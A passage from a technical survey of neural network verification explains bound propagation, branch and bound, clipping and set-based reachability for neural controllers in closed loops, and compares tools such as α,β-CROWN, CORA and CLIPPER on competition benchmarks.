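for any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line passes through the origin.

In the one-variable network, the inputs of both ReLUs range from -1 to 1, so the upper line is (z + 1)/2. With α = 1/2, the lower line is z/2. A lower bound on N needs the lower line for the left ReLU and, because of the minus sign, the upper line for the right ReLU. The upper bound needs the reverse:

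N(x) ≥ -x/2 - (x + 1)/2 = -x - 0.5

N(x) ≤ (-x + 1)/2 - x/2 = -x + 0.5

So N(x) + x lies between -0.5 and 0.5. This range still includes -0.2, but it is much narrower than the one plain intervals give. Each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, so intervals put N(x) between -1 and 1 and N(x) + x between -2 and 2. The lines give a narrower range because they bound the output in terms of x.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure that α,β-CROWN, the leading tool of this kind, uses for deeper networks. The procedure works back from the output to the input, replacing each ReLU by one of its lines according to the sign of the ReLU's coefficient. Weighted sums cause no error, so all of the looseness comes from unstable ReLUs. To draw the lines, the tool first needs l and u for every ReLU, which it gets by running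 the same procedure on the earlier part of the network. One pass takes about as much computation as a gradient.

The slope α is free, and the best choice depends on the question. If we want the lowest value of N itself, a general α gives

N(x) ≥ -(α + 0.5)x - 0.5

which is lowest at x = 1, where it equals -1 - α. With α = 1/2 the bound is -1.5, and with α = 0 it is -1, which is exactly right. For N(x) + x, on the other hand, 1/2 is already the best slope. A large network has thousands of these slopes. *Fast and Complete* (2020) introduced a fast gradient method for tightening such bounds, now known as α-CROWN. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) sets it out as a short loop: compute the bound, move every slope in the direction that improves it, push any slope that has left the range 0 to 1 back inside, and repeat. Every slope in that range gives a correct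 bound, so the tool can stop at any time without becoming unsound.

### Branch and bound

No choice of slopes settles the question about N(x) + x on the whole interval, so the verifier has to split the interval. If it splits at x = 0, the left ReLU is always on and the right ReLU always off on the left half, so neither needs approximating and N(x) = -x exactly. The same holds on the right half with the roles exchanged. N(x) + x is therefore 0 on both halves, which settles the question.

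Here, cutting the input range and fixing a ReLU have the same effect, but in larger networks they differ. Halving each of the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network gives only 32 boxes, but doing the same for a small colour image with 3,072 inputs would give 2^3072, far too many to check. Verifiers therefore tend to split the inputs of small networks and the ReLUs of large image classifiers. When choosing which input to cut, Li and colleagues prefer the one whose range multiplied by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound is largest, since it contributes most to the bound's looseness.

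Splitting ReLUs always terminates because there are only finitely many, but splitting inputs may not. For example, suppose we want to prove that N(x) + x is never negative, and the cuts never fall exactly on 0. There is then always one interval with 0 inside it, where both ReLUs are unstable and the computed lower bound is slightly negative. This is the problem of exact ties again, and in practice a small tolerance solves it.

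α,β-CROWN doesn't start splitting straight away. According to Li and colleagues, it usually first searches for a counterexample by following gradients from many starting points, and then tries a single pass of bounds without any splits. Only if both are inconclusive does it go on to branch and bound.

### Making use of the split

ReLU splitting has a complication. Suppose the verifier takes the case in which the left ReLU is on, so x ≤ 0. The left ReLU's output is now exactly -x, which leaves

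N(x) + x = -ReLU(x) ≥ -(x + 1)/2

Plain bound propagation minimises this over the whole original box and gets -1, at x = 1, which isn't part of this case. Earlier verifiers passed each case to a linear programming solver to account for such conditions. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) does without the solver by adding a multiple of the condition to the bound. In this case x ≤ 0, so βx is never positive if β ≥ 0, and -(x + 1)/2 + βx is also a valid lower bound. With β = 1/2, the x terms cancel and the bound is -0.5 everywhere, which is as good as a linear programming solver could do with the same lines.

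The tool adjusts the multipliers β along with the slopes α. Adjusting the multipliers also reveals impossible cases. If a case required both x ≤ -0.1 and x ≥ 0.1, giving both conditions the same multiplier β would add β(x + 0.1) + β(0.1 - x) = 0.2β to the bound for every x. The bound then grows without limit as β grows, which proves that the case contains no inputs. Without such a check, a verifier may keep an impossible case open forever, because further splitting will not close it. Wang and colleagues prove that their method is complete for ReLU networks.

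The whole computation consists of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors (GPUs) do very fast. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes verifiers bounding thousands of subproblems at once on GPUs. Wang and colleagues compared their method with an older verifier that splits by the same rule but uses a linear programming solver. On 100 questions about an image classifier, with a limit of one hour each, the older verifier took 2,368 seconds on average, examined about 1,000 branches per question, and ran out of time on 36%. The new one took 226 seconds, examined about 510,000 branches, and ran out of time on 6%. The older verifier's figures come from its developers, so some of the difference may be due to hardware, but the new method examines several thousand times as many branches per second.

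### Clip-and-Verify

In the case where the left ReLU is on, the best bound so far is -0.5, which still doesn't rule out -0.2. The bound is loose because the verifier still uses the upper line it drew for the range from -1 to 1, even though x ≤ 0 means that the right ReLU is off. The verifier could recompute the ranges of all neurons after every split, but on one network in *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) that can take 10 seconds per subproblem. *Clip-and-Verify* instead uses the split to shrink the input box, here to the interval from -1 to 0, and then evaluates the existing linear bounds on the smaller box, which takes 0.3 seconds on the same network. In the example, this shows that the right ReLU's input is never positive, so N(x) + x is exactly 0.

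The same trick works with bounds on the output. Suppose we want to prove that N(x) > -1.2. The lower bound -x - 0.5 proves this for every x below 0.7, but not for the whole interval, because it falls to -1.5 at x = 1. Only the piece from 0.7 to 1 is left to check, and both ReLUs are stable there.

With several inputs, the remaining region usually isn't a box. For example, if two inputs lie between 0 and 1 and must satisfy x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.5, the remaining region is a triangle. Relaxed clipping uses the smallest box that contains the triangle, a square with sides of 0.5, while complete clipping uses the triangle itself. The upper bound on x₁ + 2x₂ is 3 over the original square, 1.5 with relaxed clipping and 1 with complete clipping. Relaxed clipping takes very little computation per box. Complete clipping solves a small optimization problem for each neuron whose bounds it tightens, so with a large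 network the verifier may apply it only to the neurons that seem to matter most.

Zhou and colleagues added both to α,β-CROWN and counted the subproblems on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 2.6 million | 1.5 million |
| Stability of neural controllers | 142 million | 66 million | 5.3 million |
| Networks used in computer systems | 4.4 million | 2.3 million | 2.1 million |

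The largest reduction in subproblems is 96%, for the controllers. Fewer subproblems don't always mean less time, though. On the computer-systems benchmark, complete clipping took more than twice as long as relaxed clipping because each subproblem took longer to solve. Relaxed clipping was also slightly faster on ACAS Xu, where it proved 139 properties in a total of about two and a half minutes.

On harder problems, complete clipping seems to save more time than it takes. One task was to check a stability condition for a simple quadrotor model over a large range of states. Without clipping, the verifier did not finish in three days. It took about 58 hours with relaxed clipping, and about 22 hours and more than a billion subproblems with complete clipping. On a version with a larger range, it finished only with complete clipping.

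### Smooth activations

A sigmoid or tanh also fits between two lines over an interval, even though it has no on and off sides. Li and colleagues explain this for the sine function. Where the curve bends downwards, the straight line between its endpoints lies below it and any tangent lies above it. Where it bends upwards, the straight line lies above it and any tangent lies below. If the interval contains both kinds of bend, the tool uses suitable tangents for both the upper and lower bounds.

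To split such a neuron, the verifier picks a point s and treats z ≤ s and z ≥ s as separate cases. For tanh between 0 and 2, the straight line joining the curve's endpoints lies up to 0.28 below the curve. After a split at 1, the largest gap is 0.08 on the left piece and 0.04 on the right. The clipping methods also work here because they need only a linear condition, whichever activation it came from. Zhou and colleagues tested them on a small image-recognition transformer, which contains several nonlinear operations besides ReLU. Clipping raised the share of images for which they could prove the property from 59% to 61% and cut the time by about half.

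The gaps shrink with every split but never disappear, so here too the verifier can run forever on exact ties. Branch and bound is therefore not strictly a decision procedure for smooth networks.

### Which method for which network?

One more exact method, older than most of these tools, hands the whole problem to a general optimizer. It gives each unstable ReLU a variable d that must be 0 or 1. If z is the ReLU's input and y its output, the constraints are

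y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ud, y ≤ z - l(1 - d)

These constraints force y = z when d = 1 and y = 0 when d = 0. The result is a mixed-integer program, for which good commercial solvers exist. The solver first lets d take any value between 0 and 1, which allows exactly the triangle between the ReLU and its upper line, and then branches on any d whose value is fractional.

Mixed-integer programming works well until the solver has to branch a lot. Katz and colleagues gave the commercial solver Gurobi eight fairly easy questions about ACAS Xu networks, with four hours for each. It answered three within about a second and timed out on the other five. According to its logs, it timed out whenever it had to split cases. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Every branch of a mixed-integer search requires solving a linear program with variables for all the neurons, and GPUs do little to speed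 that up. When Zhou and colleagues replaced their own clipping routine with Gurobi, stopped after ten steps of the simplex method, it was still about 880 times slower for similar accuracy. Loose ranges make the problem worse, because a wide triangle leaves room for more fractional solutions. The method is still useful for small networks, where α,β-CROWN uses it with tight ranges from α-CROWN.

The figures that Zhou and colleagues collected show where bound propagation pulls ahead of simplex-based search. These are the numbers of properties proved:

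| Benchmark | Marabou | α,β-CROWN without clipping |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 134 | 138 |
| Small image classifiers (oval22) | 19 | 20 |
| Larger image classifier (cifar10-resnet) | 39 | 60 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 0 | 119 |
| TinyImageNet classifiers | 0 | 135 |

Marabou's results come from competition reports, and some of the others come from Zhou and colleagues' own machines, so small differences mean little. Marabou fails completely on the largest networks, but the choice of method hardly matters on networks the size of ACAS Xu, where NeuralSAT also proved 138 properties. Most controllers in this field are closer in size to ACAS Xu than to an image classifier.

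Some verifiers also combine the two approaches. NeuralSAT uses bounds inside a logical search, and BICCOS, an extension of α,β-CROWN, turns the contradictions it finds into extra linear constraints. On the small image classifiers, BICCOS raised the number of proved properties from 20 to 25, and clipping raised it to 27, out of at most 29 that any verifier could prove.

Even tools with similar totals may solve different problems. König ran five verifiers without GPU support, using their default settings, on 2,500 questions about ReLU networks that classify handwritten digits. At least one verifier solved 1,913 of the questions, but all five solved only 42. A single weak tool could make that overlap small, so the figure of 42 probably exaggerates the differences. But König also found that two strong tools in the 2022 competition, PeregriNN and nnenum, each solved many problems that the other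 did not. All of these tools date from 2022 or earlier, and some have improved since, but an engineer whose verifier returns "unknown" should probably still try another one before buying a faster computer.

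## How is the analysis carried round the control loop?

An open-loop verifier can bound the commands a network gives from a set of states, but those commands change the states that the network reads next. For closed-loop questions with a time limit, most tools therefore alternate between network and plant, once per control period:

- Take a set that contains every state the system can be in when the network runs.
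- Compute a set that contains every command the network can give from those states.
- Compute a set that contains every state the plant can pass through before the next command, and compare it with the specification.
- Start the next round from the states that are possible at the end of the period.

Every round after the first encloses a set that is already too large, so the errors can compound over the 50 rounds of the cruise control benchmark until the sets are useless.

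### Three analyses of the one-variable example

The one-variable example fits this cycle if we treat it as a plant with dx/dt = u and a control period of half a second. The state then moves in a straight line from x to x + 0.5 N(x), so checking it at the start and end of each period is enough.

The simplest analysis uses intervals. If x lies between -r and r, so does N(x), and x + 0.5 N(x) lies between -1.5r and 1.5r. The upper end combines x = r with N(x) = r, which can't happen because the network outputs -r at x = r. The analysis includes this combination because it keeps only the range of commands, not which state produces each one. The computed set therefore grows by half at every step. At the second step it reaches 2.25, which is in the unsafe region, although the true states lie between -0.25 and 0.25.

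Linear bound propagation keeps part of the missing link. With a slope of 1/2 for the lower lines, N(x) lies between -x - 0.5r and -x + 0.5r, so the next state lies between 0.5x - 0.25r and 0.5x + 0.25r. That is at most 0.75r in size, and the computed set now shrinks. If we also split the set at zero, the bounds are exact on both halves, and the analysis returns the true factor of 0.5. This is the largest |x| in each computed set:

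| Step | Intervals | Linear bounds | Linear bounds, split at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3.38 | 0.42 | 0.13 |

A verifier that optimises the slopes would find the factor of 0.5 without splitting. With a slope of 1, the next state is at least 0.25x - 0.25r, which is never below -0.5r. For larger networks, there is usually some gap between the computed bound and the true one, even with the best slopes.

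With two or more state variables, boxes cause another error, called the wrapping effect. Suppose each step rotates the state by 45 degrees around the origin, and the starting set is an upright square. The smallest upright box around the rotated square has sides about 1.41 times as long. Each later step rotates the previous box and encloses it again, so the sides grow by the same factor. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the computed box has sides 16 times as long. The wrapping effect occurs in any vehicle model in which the heading turns.

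### The motion between commands

The third step of the cycle has to cover every instant of the period, and the state of most plants doesn't change at a constant rate. For example, an object slowing down under drag might follow dx/dt = -x² in suitable units, where x is its speed, with a starting speed between 0.9 and 1 and a period of 0.1.

Tools based on Taylor models begin by guessing a range for the whole period and checking the guess. Suppose the guess is that the speed stays between 0.8 and 1. Within that range the speed falls at a rate between 0.64 and 1, so it can fall by at most 0.1 over the period. It starts at 0.9 or more, so it can't drop below 0.8, and it never rises above 1. The guess is therefore correct.

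This rough range can then bound the error of a better formula. The first terms of the Taylor series give

x(0.1) = x₀ - 0.1 x₀² + e

where x₀ is the starting speed and e is the error from cutting the series off. The error depends on the second derivative, 2x³. Since x stays between 0.8 and 1, e lies between 0.005 and 0.01. The final speed is therefore between 0.824 and 0.91, and the exact answer is 0.826 to 0.909. Using only the rates of fall would have given 0.8 to 0.936.

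A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval that bounds the error. It approximates the state reached from each starting state, so the analysis can use that information in the next round of the control loop.

### What the set representations keep

The tools differ mainly in how they represent the sets they pass from one round of the control loop to the next. A more detailed representation loses less precision but takes more computation.

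A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own coefficient between -1 and 1. Rotating a zonotope only requires rotating its centre and vectors, so the wrapping effect in the rotating square example disappears. The coefficients also record how quantities depend on each other. In the one-variable example, let x = p and u = -p + 0.5q, where u is the command, p and q lie between -1 and 1, and q stands for the error of the linear bounds. Then x + 0.5u = 0.5p + 0.25q, which is at most 0.75 because the p terms partly cancel. They could not cancel if u were represented by an interval, since the interval would not record how u depends on p.

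CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which may multiply coefficients together and so can represent curved sets such as the line of points (p, p²). An ordinary zonotope that contains this line must also contain the area inside the curve. Sasaki and colleagues point out that many operations on polynomial zonotopes take only polynomial time. CORA carries them through the network layer by layer and then through the plant, so it never has to convert between kinds of set.

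NNV, which took part in earlier competitions, uses star sets. These also consist of a centre and vectors, but any list of linear inequalities can constrain the coefficients. NNV can therefore compute the effect of a ReLU on a star set exactly. In the example, it splits the set into a piece with p ≤ 0 and a piece with p ≥ 0, then applies the corresponding linear function to each. Every unstable ReLU can double the number of pieces, so NNV also has an approximate mode that keeps a single star and encloses the ReLU's graph in a triangle.

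Hybrid zonotopes keep all those pieces in one object by letting some coefficients take only the values -1 and 1, which represent each ReLU's off and on cases. Zhang and Xu (2026) use them in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* for loops in which both the controller and the plant model are ReLU networks with memory. They compute the exact set of pairs (starting state, state at step t). In the one-variable example, the pairs for step 2 are (x, 0.25x). Keeping only the pairs whose second entry exceeds 0.1 leaves exactly those with starting states above 0.4, so the same set can be used for both forward and backward analysis.

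The exact version needs a two-valued coefficient for every unstable ReLU at every step. Zhang and Xu let the user limit the number of these coefficients. They rank the unstable ReLUs by the area of the triangle that would enclose each one, and use triangles for those that don't fit within the limit. The exact version is exact for the network that models the plant, not for the plant itself. Ivanov and colleagues note that when a network replaces a plant, it isn't clear how to carry a property of the network back to the real plant.

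POLAR, JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach all use Taylor models for the plant but treat the network differently. POLAR carries the polynomials through the network as well, while JuliaReach switches to zonotopes. CROWN-Reach computes linear bounds on the network, much as α,β-CROWN does, and combines them symbolically with the Taylor models. It computes the network bounds on GPUs and the Taylor models on CPUs. According to Akinwande and colleagues, tools with a single representation can analyse the network and plant together, but that representation comes from control theory and limits how well they can analyse large networks. They find that tools with two representations handle large networks better but have to carry the analysis across the boundary between the two.

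immrax writes differential equations for the edges of a box. A trajectory can only leave a box through one of its faces, so the upper end of each variable's range needs to move only as fast as the fastest state on that face, and the lower end only as fast as the slowest. A plant with n variables becomes an "embedding system" with 2n, and a single run of it traces a box that contains every run of the plant. If the network in the one-variable example responds continuously, the upper end r moves at the rate N(r) = -r, which is exactly right. According to Sasaki and colleagues, immrax now has a second algorithm that uses polytopes with sloping sides, which follow a trajectory through the middle of the set.

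### Verisig's translation

Verisig, built by Ivanov and colleagues, rewrites a sigmoid network in a form that existing tools for nonlinear differential equations accept. Control engineers had these tools long before they used neural networks as controllers.

The sigmoid satisfies a simple differential equation, σ'(x) = σ(x)(1 - σ(x)). Fix the neuron's input x and define g(t) = σ(tx). Then

g(0) = 0.5, dg/dt = x g (1 - g), g(1) = σ(x)

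To compute σ(x), one can start at 0.5 and follow this equation for one unit of artificial time, which is unrelated to the plant's clock. A layer is a list of such equations running in parallel. When the artificial clock reaches 1, the system jumps to the next layer, which computes the new inputs from the old outputs, resets every g to 0.5 and restarts the clock.

A system that alternates between differential equations and jumps is called a hybrid system. A network with N neurons in each hidden layer needs 2N variables, one for each neuron's input and one for its g, plus the clock and the output. The translation is exact, so all the over-approximation comes from the tool that analyses the result. Verisig uses Flow*, which is based on Taylor models. Tanh has a similar equation, with derivative 1 - tanh², but ReLU doesn't fit this scheme.

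Ivanov and colleagues illustrate the translation with a small network whose output is

u = 3σ(0.3x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 0.1) + 5σ(0.1x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.2)

for x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between 1 and 2. All the weights are positive, so the lowest output comes from the lowest inputs and the highest from the highest. That puts u between about 5.69 and 6.49, and the hybrid system must give the same range.

They then tried Verisig on Mountain Car, a standard reinforcement learning problem in which a weak car in a valley has to back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb the other. Each command u subtracts 0.1u² from the reward, and reaching the top adds 100. The property was that the car, starting at rest at any position between -0.6 and -0.4, always reaches the top with a total reward of at least 90. The network had two hidden layers of 16 neurons each.

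Flow* could not handle all the starting positions at once, because the network gives very different commands from different positions. Ivanov and colleagues divided the range into 13 pieces of unequal width and proved the property for 12 of them, which took about three hours in total. The proof failed for the piece from -0.6 to -0.59. They then ran the car from -0.6 and it earned only 88, so the failed proof reflected a real fault. They suggest retraining the network with more starting positions from that end of the range.

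The Verisig paper also compares the tool with mixed-integer programming on networks alone, with two to ten layers. The mixed-integer method approximated each sigmoid with about 100 straight pieces. It was faster on small or shallow networks, but its running time grew exponentially with depth. Verisig's running time grew in proportion to the number of layers, because it does the same computation for each layer.

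### One encoding for every time step

The cycle loses information at each handover. An alternative is to give a solver the whole run of T steps at once, as a chain of T copies of the network and plant. The solver can then use the fact that the states at steps 10 and 11 belong to the same run.

Most plants contain functions such as cosines and products, which a mixed-integer linear solver does not accept. OVERTVerify, which uses the OVERT method, bounds each nonlinear function of one variable above and below with piecewise-linear functions. OvertPoly also bounds functions of several variables, such as speed times the cosine of the heading. It places a grid over the variables, assigns a lower and an upper value to each grid point, and connects the points with flat pieces. In the mixed-integer program, binary variables select which piece of each function applies and whether each ReLU is on or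 off.

This is accurate but takes a lot of computation, because the number of binary variables grows with the number of neurons, the size of the grid and the number of steps. The encoding also requires a piecewise-linear network, which excludes sigmoid and tanh controllers. OVERTVerify and OvertPoly could handle only four of the 12 competition problems in Akinwande and colleagues' comparison.

### CLIPPER

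CLIPPER, a verifier by Akinwande and colleagues, keeps OvertPoly's enclosures but replaces the mixed-integer solver with linear bound propagation and branch and bound. Bound propagation needs one linear function below each nonlinear operation and one above it, whereas OvertPoly's enclosures have many flat pieces. CLIPPER gets the lower function by choosing a slope and raising the line until it first touches a grid value. Any slope gives a correct bound, so gradient methods can search for a good one, as they do for the slopes of ReLU bounds.

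Air drag involves the square of the speed, so take v² for v between 0 and 2, with grid points at 0, 1 and 2. Upper values of 0, 1 and 4 work, and so do lower values that are 0.25 less:

- With a slope of 2, the highest line that stays below all the lower values is 2v - 1.25, and the lowest line above the upper values is 2v. The gap between them is 1.25.
- After a split at v = 1, the left half can use a slope of 1 and the right half a slope of 3. The gap is 0.25 on both halves.

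CLIPPER puts these enclosures in the same computation graph as the neurons, with one copy of the loop for each time step, so it can propagate bounds from a late state back to the start. By default it computes a box at every step, as in the basic cycle. If a box fails the check, CLIPPER tightens it with this longer propagation.

When the bounds are still too loose, CLIPPER can split a neuron or the range of a state variable, at the initial step or a later one. For example, if a robot passes an obstacle at step 15 and it matters which side of a line it is on then, splitting the state at that step separates the two cases more directly than splitting the initial set, which may separate them badly. CLIPPER uses gradients to estimate which split would improve the bound most.

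Akinwande and colleagues compared splitting only the initial state with splitting at any step, letting the method create 96 pieces in each case on two benchmarks. Splitting at any step gave final sets whose volume was smaller by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7, but took 15 to 25% longer.

CLIPPER never chose to split a neuron in any of the experiments. On a unicycle model whose controller has 500 neurons, only seven neurons were unstable in the first pass, and most of the error came from the plant. For controllers of this size, the difficult part of the closed-loop problem seems to be the plant, and a better network verifier alone might not help much.

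These are the times in seconds for the eight problems whose specification holds. A dash means that the tool reached no proof, and "n/a" that it could not handle the problem:

| Benchmark | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | - | 12.0 | 111 |
| Cart on a spring | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | - | 562 | 984 |
| Unicycle | 79.1 | 13.3 | - | - | 3,941 | 16,348 |
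| Attitude control | 3.5 | - | 20.0 | 2.4 | n/a | n/a |
| Navigation, standard network | 865 | 265 | - | - | n/a | n/a |
| Navigation, robust network | 106 | 7.4 | - | - | n/a | n/a |
| Quadrotor | - | - | - | - | n/a | n/a |
| Spacecraft docking | - | - | - | - | n/a | n/a |

CLIPPER is much faster than the mixed-integer tools, proving in about a minute what took OVERTVerify four and a half hours. Its advantage over CORA is much smaller, with six proofs to CORA's five. Akinwande and colleagues report ten solved problems to CORA's eight, but they also count four problems whose specification is false, where a tool only had to compute the sets. CORA's final sets were the smallest on six problems and CLIPPER's on two. CLIPPER still reports its sets as boxes, so the wrapping effect probably explains why CORA is faster on the unicycle and navigation problems, where the heading turns. CORA failed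 on attitude control and an airplane model, which have 6 and 12 state variables.

Akinwande and colleagues ran all the tools themselves and checked the settings against each tool's competition scripts. CROWN-Reach has no discrete-time mode, so they had to change its source code, and its single proof is weak evidence of how it performs on the problems it was built for.

All of these results concern discrete time, so they don't cover the motion between steps. The update rule, forward Euler, adds the rate of change times the step length to the current state. This can also change the system's behaviour a great deal. The appendix to the paper gives a step of one second for the cart on a spring, but the printed result can't be right for that step. Without the rotating weight, each step changes position p and velocity v to p + v and v - p. A cart that starts with p = 0.65 and v = -0.65 is then at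 0, -1.3 and -2.6 after one, two and three steps, but the specification requires it to stay between -2 and 2. The weight can change the third position by at most 0.3, so the cart leaves this range from every allowed start. Since five tools proved the cart safe, the experiment presumably used shorter steps.

CLIPPER's other test was an emergency braking system with a camera. A network that generates images stands in for the camera, and its output goes to a convolutional controller. Cai, Fan and Bak had divided the distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 undecided. They could join at most three control steps into one network before it became too large. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these cells in 120 hours on a large graphics processor. For some cells it didn't need to analyse the network, because the car would stay clear of the obstacle even if the controller never braked.

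### What splitting costs

When the computed sets are too large, almost every tool can divide the starting set and analyse each piece separately. This tightens the linear bounds, but it does not adequately replace a good set representation.

With plain intervals on the one-variable example, the centre of each piece halves at each step, as it should, but the width grows by a factor of 1.5. Splitting makes the pieces narrower at the start, but they still grow at the same rate. With eight pieces, the false alarm comes at step 7 instead of step 2. Each further doubling of the number of pieces delays it by one or two steps, and getting through 50 steps would take about 320 million pieces. The linear bounds need only one piece for any number of steps.

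The number of pieces multiplies across dimensions, as it does with the inputs of a network. Halving every range produces 64 pieces with six state variables and 4,096 with twelve. Ivanov and colleagues' second case study was a quadrotor that had to stay within 0.32 metres of a planned path for 30 steps. The model has six state variables, but only two, both horizontal positions, varied at the start. They cut each of these two ranges into four, and the 16 proofs took about seven and a half hours. If all six variables had varied and each had needed four pieces, the 4,096 proofs would have taken about 80 days of computing at the same average time per proof.

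In practice, tools try to split only where it helps. For the navigation problems, immrax cuts the two position variables into a 15 by 15 grid and leaves the other two whole. For the unicycle, Akinwande and colleagues found that cutting the heading in half was enough. Branch and bound limits the splitting automatically, because it keeps dividing only the pieces that fail. The pieces are independent, so computers can process them in parallel, though that only divides the time by the number of processors.

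Some controllers choose from a fixed list of commands. The quadrotor's network chooses among eight, and the collision-avoidance benchmark's networks choose among nine advisories. If a set of states lies across the boundary between two choices, the analysis has to follow both, and each branch may divide again at the next step. Ivanov and colleagues say that this branching, more than the larger number of variables, made the quadrotor harder to verify than Mountain Car. In the worst case, eight choices over 30 steps give about 10^27 paths.

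### Finding a violation and confirming it

No refinement of the sets can prove an unsafe system safe, so tools also look for counterexamples. CORA and CROWN-Reach try sample starting states, while JuliaReach picks one starting point to examine. α,β-CROWN uses gradients to make its search more directed. Li and colleagues explain that after each step, it moves any candidate that has left the allowed set back into it. For a closed loop, the gradient has to pass through every copy of the network and plant up to the time of the suspected violation. The search can also choose disturbances if the specification allows them.

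A simulated violation still needs checking, because numerical error can produce a false one. Suppose the object under drag starts at a speed of exactly 0.9, and a speed below 0.825 after 0.1 time units counts as a violation. One Euler step gives 0.9 - 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.819, which looks like a violation, but the exact speed is 0.8257, so there is none.

JuliaReach, like CORA, therefore encloses the suspicious run with set-based methods, starting from a single point. This confirms the violation only if the computed set lies entirely inside the unsafe states at some moment or, for a reach property, stays outside the goal for the whole time limit. For example, the Taylor model puts the object's speed between 0.824 and 0.829, which confirms the violation if the speed must be at least 0.83. If the minimum is 0.825 instead, the set contains speeds on both sides of it, and the result is inconclusive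 until shorter time steps or more terms make the set narrower.

Confirming a violation is usually much easier than proving safety, because the reachable set starts as a single point and grows less. Confirmation can still fail over long runs or when the plant magnifies small differences. The tool may then find a run that looks unsafe but be unable to prove the system safe or unsafe.

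## What have current tools proved?

Two yearly competitions are the best public record of what verifiers can do. ARCH-COMP has a category for closed-loop questions, about plants with neural network controllers, and VNN-COMP covers open-loop questions, about networks alone. VNN-COMP includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while no controller in ARCH-COMP has more than a thousand neurons.

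### The closed-loop competition of 2026

ARCH-COMP is a friendly competition, and its organisers do not rank the tools. Developers agree on the benchmarks in an online forum, choose their own settings for each one, and submit their tools as Docker images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. All the tools run on the same server, with a 64-core processor and 995 GB of memory. In 2026, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks, some with several variants that have different controllers or starting speeds.

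Sasaki and colleagues report these verdicts, with times in seconds. "Violated" means the developers report a run that breaks the specification, and a dash means they gave no result.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | proved, 3.2 | proved, 2.9 | proved, 0.1 | proved, 0.5 |
| Cart on a spring (stay within limits) | proved, 9.0 | proved, 2.9 | - | proved, 66 |
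| Unicycle | proved, 8.0 | proved, 10.5 | - | proved, 7.1 |
| Single pendulum | proved, 4.1 | proved, 0.6 | violated, 0.03 | proved, 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | unknown, 5.6 | proved, 67 | - | proved, 825 |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | violated, 5.6 | violated, 1.2 | - | violated, 0.4 |
| Airplane | violated, 6.8 | violated, 6.1 | - | violated, 1.9 |
| Attitude control | proved, 5.2 | proved, 3.2 | unclear | proved, 7.2 |
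| Quadrotor | proved, 33 | proved, 3,466 | - | unknown |
| CartPole | proved for a smaller starting set, 227 | unknown, 6.5 | - | - |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown, 95 | - | - | unknown |

Counting every variant, CORA and CROWN-Reach each produced 14 proofs and found 7 violations, although one of CORA's proofs covers only part of the starting set. JuliaReach produced 11 proofs and found 4 violations. The three tools' results never conflicted, which is mildly reassuring because different teams wrote the tools and each represents sets differently.

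CORA and CROWN-Reach did much better here than in Akinwande and colleagues' discrete-time comparison, where neither proved the quadrotor safe. The time model was different, and different people chose the settings. It is hard to say which difference mattered more.

The times are only a rough guide to which method is faster. The tools use different programming languages, and some run their subproblems in parallel, while JuliaReach ran its 240 pieces of the cart problem one after another. CROWN-Reach can use a graphics processor to speed up its network bounds, but the server's published specification does not list one.

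### Quadrotor, double pendulum and airplane

The quadrotor is the largest system that any tool proved safe. It has 12 state variables, and its controller has three hidden layers of 64 neurons each. The three positions and three velocities each start anywhere between -0.4 and 0.4, while the angles and rotation rates start at zero. Within 5 seconds, the controller must bring the altitude to between 0.94 and 1.06 and hold it there.

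CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach had to cut the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes, even though it processed them in parallel. JuliaReach succeeded only when each of the six starting ranges was a hundredth of its original width. This shrinks the starting set to a trillionth of its original volume, so the proof is almost no evidence about the full benchmark.

The double pendulum has two links, one on top of the other, with a motor torque on each. The names of its two controllers are misleading, because the "more robust" one is the one that fails. It also faces a stricter test, which requires it to keep both angles and both angular velocities between -1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 seconds. The other controller must keep them between -1.7 and 2 for one second. CROWN-Reach found a violation by starting all four variables at 1.3, the top of their starting ranges. Nobody tested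 both controllers against the same specification, so the results don't show which is safer.

For the "less robust" controller, CROWN-Reach needed 225 pieces and JuliaReach needed 72. CORA stopped after less than six seconds and returned "unknown", though different settings might well have produced a proof.

The airplane also has 12 state variables, and its controller sets three forces and three turning moments. For 2 seconds, the plane must drift no more than 1 unit sideways from its path, and its three angles must stay between -1 and 1. All three tools run on this benchmark found violations. In JuliaReach's run, every velocity and angle started at 1, the top of its range, and the plane broke the sideways limit within seven control periods, or 0.7 seconds. This start is harsh because the angles are already at their limits. The model also sets the mass, the gravity and the main moments of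 inertia to 1, so the failure is weak evidence about real aircraft. But it shows that a tool can find and confirm a fault in a 12-variable system in a few seconds, whereas CROWN-Reach took nearly an hour to prove a system of that size safe.

### Collision avoidance with a simplified pilot

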